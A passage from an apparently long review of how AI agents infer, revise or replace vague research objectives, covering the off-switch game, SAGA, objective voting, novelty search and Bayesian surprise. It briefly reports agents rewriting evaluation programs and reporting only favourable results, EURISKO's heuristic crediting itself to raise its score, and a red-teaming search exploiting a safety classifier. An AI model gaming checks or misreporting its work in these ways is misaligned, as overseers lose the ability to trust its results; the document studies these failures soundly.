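$P(w)$ is the agent's prior, $w^\top\tilde{\phi}$ is how good the resulting behaviour would be if $w$ were the true objective, and $\beta$ is how competent the agent assumes the designer is. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over every objective the designer could have written. Without it, the posterior would favour any $w$ under which all behaviour scores highly.

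The same reasoning applies to a research assignment. A researcher tells an agent to lower a model's error rate on a test set and expects it to use the training data provided. The agent finds another dataset online that may contain some of the test questions. The researcher might care only about the error rate, or might care about it only if the model has never seen the questions. The provided data didn't overlap with the test set, so the researcher would have given the same instruction in either case. If the agent thought the two possibilities equally likely before receiving the instruction, it should still think so afterward.

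Maximising the average reward over the posterior would ignore most of this uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward. In the simplest simulated worlds, the robot reliably avoided lava that nobody had penalised. It did so less reliably when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that could misidentify lava.

Such caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. This would be a serious drawback in research, where a discovery may look unlike anything the researcher had in mind.

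The method also needs a list of candidate objectives that includes something close to the true one, which is hard to write when the goal is vague. It assumes that designers' mistakes are random rather than systematic. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several stated objectives, each written for its own environment, and combines them into one posterior. This is similar to specifying a goal with several benchmarks. The calculation treats the stated objectives as independent given the true one, so the agent will be too confident if a designer forgets the same thing every time.

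### When an agent should ask

The agent could also ask the researcher about the new dataset. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when asking pays. An agent can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let a person approve or stop it. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, with doing nothing worth 0, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person approves. The gain from asking over the better of the other two options is

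$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}.$$

Suppose it is equally likely that only the error rate matters or that overlap with the test matters. Using the dataset is worth 10 in the first case and −30 in the second, where using it would invalidate months of work. Using it without asking has an expected value of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 30 = -10$, so the agent should leave it alone. A researcher who always judges correctly would approve only in the first case, so asking is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$.

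If the researcher judges correctly only with probability $q$, asking is worth $0.5 \times 10q - 0.5 \times 30(1-q) = 20q - 15$, which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.75. At 0.9 the agent gains 3 by asking, and at 0.7 it loses 1. Interruptions also take up the researcher's time, and accounting for that raises the threshold further.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person before acting never makes the expected outcome worse, and improves it whenever the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad. But an agent that is certain what an action is worth has no reason to defer to someone who might be wrong. They argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that an agent will defer to a fallible person only if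 it is uncertain. In research, the case for asking reviewers therefore weakens as they become less reliable, unless aids such as debate between models improve their judgement.

The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and a robot have the same reward function, but only the person knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines the reward. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even if nobody rewards teaching or learning directly.

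In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.49$, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but a robot that saw this would probably make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that understands the signal will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain about 4. Similarly, a researcher may teach an agent more with a borderline case than with a typical example of good work.

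The person in these models already knows what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps this assumption, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes a slightly weaker one, that the designer knows the true objective implicitly. Both assumptions may be false in open-ended research. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is honest may not have decided, even implicitly, whether misleading omissions count. If asked, they would be guessing, and the agent might treat their guess as settled.

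### Research agents that ask

Some recent agents ask questions without computing a posterior over objectives. Most of these are "deep research" agents, which search for information and write a report. The agent in *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025) asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous and writes its own rubric for checking the report. *IDRBench* (2026), a test of how such agents interact with users, includes instructions to weigh the benefit of a question against the burden and delay it causes. An agent that decides to ask may ask the user up to two questions.

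Asking people a question at the start can't settle every choice. *Atlas* (2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and engineers whose agents ran for between under half an hour and more than 19 hours. Their written plans did not fully specify the choices their agents made along the way, so the participants had to work out afterwards how those choices related to the goal. One participant kept the objectives and preferences in a file and told the agent to consult it at every review.

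*InterDeepResearch* (2026) describes a design that lets users pause an agent, add requirements and redirect it without starting again. Under the stricter rules in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), an agent submits a research proposal and may change direction only if a supervisor approves a formal request. The supervisor rejects premature changes, which can keep the agent to an approved aim, but may not suggest new directions, even better ones.

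### How well people judge untested ideas

Reviewers usually compare research plans, or decide whether an agent should change direction, before anyone has done the work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how reliable such judgements are. They took ideas that experts had rated in an earlier study, all proposing new ways of prompting language models. Experts had written some of the ideas, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest.

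They then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the idea. Each spent an average of 103 hours implementing it, and could change experimental details but not the core method. They then wrote short papers about the results, which another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed on a scale from 1 to 10.

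| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with only 24 AI and 19 human ideas, these differences were not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

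The early ratings also did little to predict which ideas within each group would succeed. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The correlation between excitement scores for AI ideas was −0.32. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate positive correlation, at least for the human ideas.

Changes during the projects explain little of the drop. The researchers made about three changes to each idea, mostly to datasets, models and prompts. In six AI projects they used automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human participants, but leaving those projects out did not alter the conclusions.

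A better explanation is that the reviewers considered different things before and after execution. Beforehand, they often assumed a method would work and rated how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they saw the results and also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and poorly chosen measures. They could have spotted some of these problems in the original proposals.

This weakens part of the evidence for rubric training. In 73% of comparisons, experts thought the trained model's research plan would lead to better outcomes, but nobody carried out the plans. The result for scientific taste is even less secure, because the ideas were also untested and were judged by language models.

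Si and colleagues studied a narrow kind of research and an older model, and they call for replications with more people and in other fields. Newer models may propose ideas that hold up better when executed. The scores after execution are still opinions, although reviewers who can see results have much more evidence to judge from.

Carrying out every idea would take too much time, so Si and colleagues suggest training models on the records of completed projects to predict outcomes. These models would learn from results instead of first impressions. But their training data would have to come from projects whose success someone could measure, so they would probably be least reliable for questions with no agreed measure yet, such as whether an AI model is honest.

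## Agents that propose and revise their own objectives

Si and colleagues found that reviewers noticed many flaws in research ideas only after someone had carried out the ideas. People often discover the flaws in an objective the same way. A chemist who ranks molecules by predicted potency may find that nobody can synthesize the top ten, and will then add a score for ease of synthesis.

Several recent systems use language models to revise their objectives. An inner loop searches for candidates that score well on the current objectives. In an outer loop, a language model examines those candidates, identifies what the objectives missed and writes new ones. An agent can therefore start from a rough goal, but the system still needs a way to judge whether each new objective is an improvement.

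### The two loops in SAGA

*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that proposes and revises its own objectives as it designs molecules, materials and chemical processes. Three language-model agents run its outer loop. A planner proposes objectives, an implementer turns each one into a program that returns a score, and an analyzer examines what the search produced. The inner search can use any optimisation method. By default, a language model combines the best candidates so far into new ones.

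```
read the goal, background, starting objectives    # people write these
repeat for a set number of rounds:
    planner proposes objectives and weights       # people edit (co-pilot)
    implementer finds or writes a scoring program for each
        if it cannot, planner proposes something else
    repeat until the budget runs out:             (inner search)
        generate new candidates from the best so far
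        score them on every objective and combine the scores
        keep the best
    analyzer reports what is wrong with them      # people edit (co-pilot, semi-pilot)
    if the goal appears to be met, stop
choose final candidates from all rounds
test them on measures hidden from the agents      # people choose these
```

On "autopilot", people do not intervene during the rounds. They still write the goal and background, usually supply some starting objectives, and choose the tests at the end.

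In SAGA, an objective consists of a description, a direction (maximize or minimize) and often a weight. It can score each candidate, score the whole population, or act as a pass-or-fail filter. If no existing program fits the description, the implementer searches the web for a suitable method, writes the code and tests it. SAGA can therefore pursue only aims that a program can score, a limitation that Du and colleagues acknowledge.

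### How a search exploits a fixed objective

Nobody can synthesise millions of molecules to see which ones kill bacteria, so designers use predictive models as proxies. A strong search tends to settle on unfamiliar molecules that the models score too highly.

Du and colleagues compared SAGA with searches that kept the starting objectives throughout. On antibiotics, the fixed-objective search raised predicted activity but produced molecules that looked less like usable drugs. On magnets, it found strongly magnetic materials without rare elements, but their crystals were not stable enough. The clearest case was in chemical engineering, where the only objective was the purity of two separated liquids. The search designed a plant that separated them fully but included equipment that did not affect the separation, because the objective did not penalize extra equipment.

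With antibiotics, SAGA's analyzer found that the more active molecules tended to be less drug-like (a correlation of −0.37). It also found that 80% of the highly active ones contained primary amines, chemical groups that the body can break down quickly, so the planner added a score for metabolic stability. Experts later confirmed that the new scoring program was correct.

### Two rounds of revision

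The log of one autopilot run illustrates the outer loop. The goal was to design a nanobody (a small antibody-like protein) that binds PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to escape the immune system. The starting objectives came from existing protein-design methods, and the table gives the weights of the main ones.

| Objective | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the overall predicted structure | 3 | 1 | 1 |
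| Confidence in the predicted binding | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Low positional error where the proteins meet | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Hydrogen bonds between the proteins | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Salt bridges (attractions between opposite charges) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Surface area buried by binding | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Few sequence features that cause development problems | 2 | 3 | 3 |

After the first round, confidence in the predicted binding averaged 0.405, well below the 0.7 that counts as high. Some designs had no salt bridges, and many had sequences that would be hard to develop into a drug. The analyzer attributed these problems to the weights, because several of the heaviest objectives rewarded confidence in the predicted structure. The planner changed four weights and added two objectives, one measuring how well the two surfaces fit together and the other whether the nanobody touched parts of PD-L1 that have changed little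 in evolution.

In the second round, the score for development problems improved from 168 to 153 and the designs gained 0.4 salt bridges on average. But they lost 0.3 hydrogen bonds and some buried surface, and confidence in the binding did not change. The planner gave more weight to the measures that had got worse. It also added a penalty for buried polar atoms without a bonding partner, and a count of contacts with the site on PD-L1 that matters for the immune response. The contact count is important because a nanobody could bind firmly to the wrong part of PD-L1 and have no useful effect. In the two runs with human supervision, a person asked for this measure at the same stage. However, the autopilot planner had some help from the background text, which already named the important contacts.

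The logs also show that revising objectives depends largely on judgement. The autopilot planner lowered the weight on binding confidence so that other objectives would count for more. In the semi-pilot run, binding confidence was similarly low and had fallen slightly, but the planner raised its weight. Both planners gave sensible reasons, and the loop could not test which was right.

### What the designs achieved

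Du and colleagues tried SAGA on six design problems in five fields.

| Design problem | Some starting objectives | Some later additions | Final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Activity, novelty, low toxicity | Metabolic stability, drug likeness | Computer and laboratory |
| Nanobodies | Binding confidence, bonds | Surface fit, contact with the right site | Computer and laboratory |
| DNA that activates genes only in liver cells | High activity in liver cells, low in two other cell types | Binding sites for liver proteins, chemical stability | Computer |
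| Magnets without rare earths | Magnetic density, low supply risk | A direct penalty for rare-earth elements | Computer |
| Superhard materials | Two measures of stiffness | Hardness, brittleness, stability | Computer |
| Separation of two liquids | Purity | Process complexity, material efficiency | Computer |

For the antibiotics, the researchers tested 28 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli*. Four reduced its growth by more than 80% when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane more permeable. One of the four also did little harm to human cells at its effective dose. It is structurally unlike known antibiotics, but it needs to be more potent and enter bacteria more easily.

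The main text describes these compounds as SAGA's top designs, but according to the supplement, the researchers looked for obtainable compounds similar to the designs and scored those again, and a human expert chose which ones to test. Some of the designs came from co-pilot runs, in which people had edited the objectives.

Of the 24 nanobodies tested, three bound PD-L1. The combined score SAGA developed separated these three from the others (p = 0.03), and no single measure did so at the 0.05 threshold. Three binders are very few to base a conclusion on, but the result bears directly on whether agents can write a good objective, because it compares the objective with physical binding tests.

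Both laboratory tests included only SAGA's designs, so they can't show that revising the objectives helped. The evidence that it helped comes from computer tests, where SAGA usually did better than the fixed search on measures hidden from the agents. On antibiotics, however, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the fixed search, because the written goal included drug likeness and SAGA's planner could read it, but the fixed search had no starting objective for drug likeness. A chemist who turned the whole written goal into objectives at the start might have removed much of SAGA's advantage there.

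Du and colleagues also gave SAGA's final antibiotic objectives to REINVENT4, an older molecule-design program, and REINVENT4's results improved. This suggests that the objectives themselves were better, regardless of the search method.

### Voting among proxies for a known goal

In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) let agents write objectives for a problem whose goal was clear from the start. They wanted a 3-SAT solver that stays fast as the number of variables grows. A 3-SAT problem has many true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the solver has to find values that make every clause true.

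They still needed proxies because large tests take a lot of computation and small ones can mislead. A solver that looks fast on 100 variables may be far too slow on 1,000. So one agent wrote programs that predict a solver's worth from limited results, while others designed new solvers. The final archive contained 414 solvers and 42 objectives, including one objective written by a person.

Instead of replacing one objective with the next, the system combines all of them in a weighted vote:

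1. Each objective ranks all the solvers.
2. For each pair of objectives, the system computes how far their rankings agree, using Kendall's $\tau$ (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones).
3. Each objective $i$ receives a weight

$$w_i \propto \max(\tilde{\tau}_i, 0)\times 0.9^{\,a_i},$$

where $\tilde{\tau}_i$ is its median agreement with the other objectives and $a_i$ is its age in rounds.

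4. A solver's final score is the weighted average of its ranks.

Suppose three objectives have median agreements of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, and the first is five rounds old while the others are new. The first gets a weight of $0.8 \times 0.9^5 = 0.47$, the second 0.6 and the third 0. After scaling, the first two have 44% and 56% of the vote. Another agent periodically reviews the objectives and can raise or lower their weights.

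The vote corrected at least one serious mistake. The person's objective ranked one solver second because its results on small problems followed a neat curve, although nobody had tested it beyond 320 variables. The combined ranking put it 172nd.

On problems with 2,560 variables, the leading solver from the vote needed less than 1/38 as many steps as a tuned version of the original. But further runs do not show that evolving objectives work better than a good fixed one. The table gives the largest problem size at which each run's best solver solved most instances within its budget. Every run started from a solver that could handle problems with 453 variables.

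| Objective | After 56 new solvers | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving vote | 905 | 1,280 |
| Evolving vote without the reviewing agent | 905 | 905 |
| The person's objective, fixed (first run) | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| The person's objective, fixed (second run) | 640 | 640 |
| Share of problems solved at 320 variables, fixed | 453 | 453 |

The person's objective produced both the best result and one of the worst. There are too few runs to tell whether the vote is more reliable or only beat the second run by chance. In the last row, the objective had nothing left to reward once solvers could handle 320 variables, so the search made no progress.

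Zhang and colleagues kept the written goal, the test problems and the computing budgets fixed during each run. The test problems were all "planted", meaning the researchers generated them around a known solution. On hard unplanted problems with 640 variables, the leading solver took about 124,000 steps, while the tuned original took 71,000. None of the 42 objectives could have revealed this weakness, because they all used results from planted problems.

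### Objectives that evolve without a fixed end

*Habitats*, a system from Google DeepMind, goes further and gives the search no task at all. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, evolve a population of reward functions, each a short program that scores what an agent does in a simple environment. One environment is a set of cards that the agent can draw, play or discard, and the other three are simulated physical systems such as a hopping robot. The system trains a separate policy on each reward, then scores every policy on every reward. If $F_{ij}$ is the score of policy $i$ on reward $j$, reward $i$ survives only if

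$$F_{ii} = \max_k F_{ki} \quad\text{and}\quad F_{ii} > F_{\text{random},\,i}.$$

A reward is kept only if the policy trained on it scores at least as well on that reward as every other policy in the population, and better than random behaviour. Suppose one reward counts cards on the table and another counts cards drawn. If the policy trained on the table reward draws more cards than the policy trained on the drawing reward, the drawing reward is removed. One language model then uses all the scores to choose what kinds of reward to try next, and another writes them.

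This produced behaviour 2.5 times as diverse as asking a model for rewards independently, and 1.8 times as diverse as having it modify the survivors without an overall plan. The evolved policies were also useful for other purposes. Bolouri and colleagues chose ten card tasks before the evolution began and later trained a controller to switch among 15 evolved policies. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller did better overall than policies trained directly on each task for 20,000 episodes. The evolved policies had already been trained, though, so this approach did not necessarily require less training in total.

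The environments, the training method and the survival rule never change. The survival rule removes rewards that are impossible to learn or that another policy satisfies better, but it can't remove pointless ones. A reward for drawing a card and immediately discarding it could survive indefinitely. The evidence that some of the behaviour was worth having comes from the ten tasks, which people chose.

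### A theory of where objectives come from

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose its own goals in the first place. He starts from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent in state $s$ tries to maximise its expected future reward. If its goal is to reach state $g$, it receives a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and the value of following policy $\pi$ is

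$$V_g^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_g(s_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Gershman then adds a second decision problem above the first. Its state is a pair $m = (g, \omega)$, where $g$ is the current goal and $\omega$ is the agent's internal condition, and its actions are choices of a new goal. A subjective function is the value function of this upper problem. It is subjective because it depends on $\omega$, so two agents in the same surroundings can have reason to choose different goals.

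Many functions fit this definition, so Gershman lists what a good one should do. It should lead the agent to many different goals and let it move on quickly from those it has achieved. It should reuse calculations the agent already makes and should not depend heavily on how someone describes the agent's states. It should also be hard to satisfy by self-deception, since an agent that picks its own rewards could label everything rewarding.

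His main example is expected prediction error. At each step, the agent compares what it gets with its own estimate of the value, $\hat{V}$:

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat{V}_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}_g(s_t).$$

When the agent adds up these errors with the same discounting, each estimate added at one step cancels with the one subtracted at the next. If the estimates stay fixed meanwhile, only the rewards and the first estimate remain:

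$$U_g^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t\right] = V_g^{\pi}(s) - \hat{V}_g(s).$$

A goal is attractive if the agent can do better at it than it currently estimates. If a goal's true value is 0.7 and the agent estimates 0.2, the expected prediction error is 0.5. The error is 0 for a mastered goal with a true and estimated value of 0.9, and also for an impossible goal that the agent correctly values at 0. Declaring everything rewarding does not help either, because the agent's estimates soon rise to match the rewards.

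The theory explains why an agent might keep finding new goals, but not why those goals should matter to anyone else. A research agent that followed this rule would abandon an important problem once it expected no more pleasant surprises, and might prefer a trivial problem it had underestimated. Curiosity-like drives based on novelty have the same limitation.

### The regress objection

Zhang and colleagues state the main objection to this kind of research themselves. An agent that optimises the objective itself needs a further objective for judging which changes are improvements, which moves the problems of specification and gaming up one level. They try to avoid the regress by combining many objectives instead of choosing a single higher one. But their voting rule is also a standard for judging objectives, because it favours those that agree with the majority.

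| System | What people hold constant | What decides how much a new objective counts |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | The written goal, the type of candidate and the final tests | How the agents, or a supervising person, interpret the goal |
| 3-SAT search | The written goal, the test problems and the budgets | Agreement with other objectives, adjusted by a reviewing agent |
| Habitats | The environment, the training method and the survival rule | Whether its own policy is the best at it |

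Agreement among objectives is a poor standard when they share a source. The same language model wrote nearly all of the 3-SAT objectives, and a group of 23 similar ones held 74% of the vote. The reviewing agent should have been a check on this, but after its adjustments the group held 90%. Later objectives relied more on results from large problems, so the group may well have been right, but the vote would have looked much the same if the group had been wrong.

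Bowkis and colleagues warn that mistakes at this level can also spread to later work. This can easily happen in SAGA because its implementer reuses scoring programs from earlier rounds when a new objective has a similar description. A subtly wrong program for metabolic stability could misdirect every later round, and then the work of anyone who borrowed the objectives for another system.

The regress can often stop at something outside the loop, such as an experiment or an expert. The laboratory test for binding does not depend on any of SAGA's scores, and 21 of the 24 nanobodies failed it, however promising they had looked. Running a 3-SAT solver on a large problem likewise shows whether the solver works at that scale. In one co-pilot run, a scientist looked at ten molecules, saw that some would be hard to make, and asked for a score that the starting objectives lacked.

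The reply works only if the outside check measures the real aim, comes soon enough to change the objectives, and cannot be altered by the agents. Experiments did not correct SAGA's objectives in this way because the laboratory results came at the end. Du and colleagues leave using such results within the loop to future work. The planted 3-SAT problems were a real experiment, but they measured something narrower than the written goal. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents more freedom in early trials, some agents drifted from the goal, rewrote the evaluation programs or reported only favourable results.

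Alignment research often lacks an outside check on an agent's revised objectives. No experiment today can settle whether a future model will be honest, and experts may make the same mistake as the agent. An agent that revises honesty tests could try each new version on models trained to lie, but this would not show whether the test misses a kind of dishonesty that nobody has thought to train.

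## Search guided by novelty, surprise and interest

People who can't say in advance what a discovery would look like may still recognise the signs of one, such as a result that is unlike earlier results, contradicts expectations, or reveals that two apparently unrelated ideas are the same. Some systems search for these signs instead of pursuing a stated goal. If the signs are similar in every field, nobody has to write a new objective for each research question.

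### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat built an early system of this kind, AM, for his doctoral thesis at Stanford University in 1976. AM started with about 115 simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for developing concepts and judging how interesting they are. Lenat gave it no specific theorem to prove or problem to solve.

AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising its definition. Each heuristic that proposed a task also supplied reasons for doing it, with numerical ratings. AM combined these ratings with the "worth" of the concepts involved and did the highest-ranked task next. A concept became more interesting if, for example, it had some examples but not many, or if two different definitions turned out to describe the same thing.

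One of AM's heuristics was to take an interesting function and study the inputs that give extreme outputs. AM had already built up numbers, multiplication and divisors from its concepts about sets, so it examined numbers with unusually few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. It then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). AM could not prove either conjecture, and mathematicians already knew both.

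AM then produced fewer and fewer worthwhile concepts, which Lenat blamed on heuristics that suited sets better than numbers. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, argued that the published account differed from the program in important respects and left unclear how much the heuristics had contributed to the results. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), explained that AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. In a field without such a notation, the same heuristics would have had mostly meaningless concepts to choose from.

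Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also modify its heuristics. Each heuristic had a worth, which rose when the heuristic helped find something valuable. EURISKO's best-known success was a fleet design that won a national tournament of the war game *Traveller* in 1981. Lenat guided the search closely, however, and claimed about 60% of the credit.

EURISKO gave each heuristic a worth score, which was a proxy for how much the heuristic contributed. One heuristic that the program created soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that whenever a valuable new discovery appeared, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is reward hacking, and it happened in a program that had considerable freedom to choose its own direction but still had a score. Lenat eventually had to put a small part of the code where the program could not change it.

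### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley later argued that ambitious objectives mislead a search because the stepping stones to a major achievement often look nothing like it. For example, engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and other electrical uses decades before anyone used them to build a computer. Vacuum tubes would have scored almost nothing for "resemblance to a computer", so a search that kept only high scorers would have discarded them. The argument does not apply to modest goals, where each step forward usually raises the score.

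In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested an alternative called novelty search. It works as follows:

1. Run each candidate and record what it did as a point $x$ in a space of behaviours.
2. Compute the candidate's average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, both in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

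3. Make small random changes to the candidates with the highest $\rho$ to produce the next generation.
4. Add the most novel behaviours to the archive, so that the search gains little by returning to them.

One experiment compared novelty search with a conventional search on simulated robots in two mazes. The conventional search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, which led them into dead ends separated from the exit by a wall. In the harder maze, it found a way out in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which rewarded robots for finishing where few others had, succeeded in 39.

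People still made an important choice when they described a robot's behaviour by its final position. In a closed maze, a search that keeps reaching new positions will eventually reach the exit. If they had instead described behaviour by the speed of the robot's wheels, the search could have found endless new patterns of speed without leaving the first corridor.

The maze's walls also helped novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley opened one so that robots could wander off indefinitely, the method rarely found the exit. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to using diversity alone in science, where there are vastly more possible hypotheses than anyone could test and many regions of the hypothesis space are unlikely to contain discoveries.

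In a 2010 paper, Lehman and Stanley responded by adding a minimal criterion. A candidate that fails it gets no credit for novelty, however unusual its behaviour. In the open maze, a criterion could require the robot to stay within the original walls. This narrows the search without specifying a direction. However, someone has to know what makes a candidate worthless, and the search gets little guidance until it finds a candidate that passes.

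Another approach is to model what people find interesting. *OMNI* (2023), by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, asks a language model which new tasks would be interesting, given what an agent can already do. The agent then practises tasks that are both interesting by this standard and learnable, instead of endless trivial variations on what it has mastered. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this would work for science, because scientists disagree so much about what is interesting.

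A search can also exploit errors in the model that judges its candidates. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, a project that searched for many different prompts that would make a chat model respond unsafely. Its algorithm kept an archive of varied prompts and favored those whose responses a classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. Some prompts were so unusual that the classifier began rating harmless responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with attacks that did not work. The team then used a judge that compared responses instead of scoring them one at a time, and this judge was harder to exploit. Searching for variety did not prevent reward hacking and may have made it more likely, since classifiers are least reliable on unfamiliar text.

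### Bayesian surprise

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses a computable quantity in place of interest. Its search favours hypotheses whose test results change a language model's estimate of whether they are true. *AutoDS* (Majumder and Agarwal, 2025) introduced a prototype in July 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the hosted version that Ai2 launched in February 2026.

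A user supplies a dataset but no research question. AutoDiscovery proposes a hypothesis and asks the model several times whether it is true. It then writes and runs a statistical test, and asks again with the results in view. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the later belief (the posterior) from the earlier one (the prior). For a yes-or-no claim with probability $p$ before the test and $q$ after it, this is

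$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

| Belief before | Belief after | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.76 |

Overturning a confident belief therefore counts for almost five times as much as settling an open question, and confirming one of the model's existing beliefs counts for very little.

AutoDiscovery represents the model's belief as a distribution over probabilities, and its search uses a yes-or-no reward that depends only on whether the average belief has crossed 0.5. With GPT-4o, it asks for 30 answers before the test and 30 after, and calculates the later belief from all 60. As a result, a small change in belief can count as a surprise when a much larger one does not. If the model says "true" 16 times before the test and 10 times after, the average belief drops from 0.53 to 0.44, which counts as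 a surprise. If it says "true" 30 times before and only once after, the average drops from 0.97 to 0.52, which does not.

The search arranges hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis builds on earlier results in its branch. To decide which branch to extend, AutoDiscovery adds the branch's rate of surprises to a bonus for branches it has rarely tried:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{surprises}}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}},$$

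where $N$ is the number of tests in the branch, $N_{\text{parent}}$ the number in the larger branch it belongs to, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose $C = 1$ and the parent has 12 tests. A branch with 4 surprises in 10 tests gets 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10, while a branch with none in 2 tests gets 0 + 1.58 = 1.58. The search tries the neglected branch next.

On 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search strategies with the same budget of 500 hypotheses. Surprise was measured relative to the language model, so this comparison shows that the search is good at raising the score it optimizes. With a newer reasoning model, o4-mini, AutoDiscovery did no better than a simple search that always extended the most successful branch.

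### When the surprise comes from a mistake

A faulty experiment can easily be more surprising than a sound one. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to the hypothesis that older patients in a dataset have worse memory. A correct analysis might raise this to 95%, for a surprise of 0.02 nats. If a bug reverses the ages, the result could lower the probability to 10%, for a surprise of 1.76 nats. A search guided by surprise would then favour the faulty result and generate further hypotheses from it.

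Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged that about 98% were valid and that the code implemented a similar share faithfully. At a 2% fault rate, 4 of every 200 tests would be faulty. In later runs with a similar system, about 85 of every 200 tests were surprising, so faulty tests would make up at most about 5% of the surprises. But in a mature field, where perhaps 8 of every 200 tests are surprising, faulty tests could make up half of the surprises.

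Agents can also misread a sound experiment. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined an agent's failed attempts to discover altered physical laws from simulated experiments. The most common errors were claims that the agent's own data did not support, including misread and invented results. They write that "belief change alone is not necessarily progress." Their system rechecks every hypothesis against all the experiments so far, and also counts finding a gap in the current explanations as progress. It made fewer unsupported claims and found the right law more often. Each of these tests had a hidden correct answer, so the work addresses whether a belief is justified but leaves open whether the question was worth asking.

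### Whether people were surprised too

Agarwal and colleagues also asked people about 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, and compared Bayesian surprise with simpler rewards that come from asking the model whether a hypothesis is surprising, interesting or useful.

| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interest rating (0 to 1) | Usefulness rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
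| The model calls it surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The model calls it interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The model calls it useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was clearly the best predictor of human surprise. The participants had a master's degree or PhD in a scientific or technical subject and were recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The paper calls them domain experts, but not all of them knew the field. They spent about a minute on each hypothesis. In the questionnaire they reported what they believed about it, so "surprising" presumably means that their belief disagreed with AutoDiscovery's result. If so, a wrong result would also have counted as a surprise.

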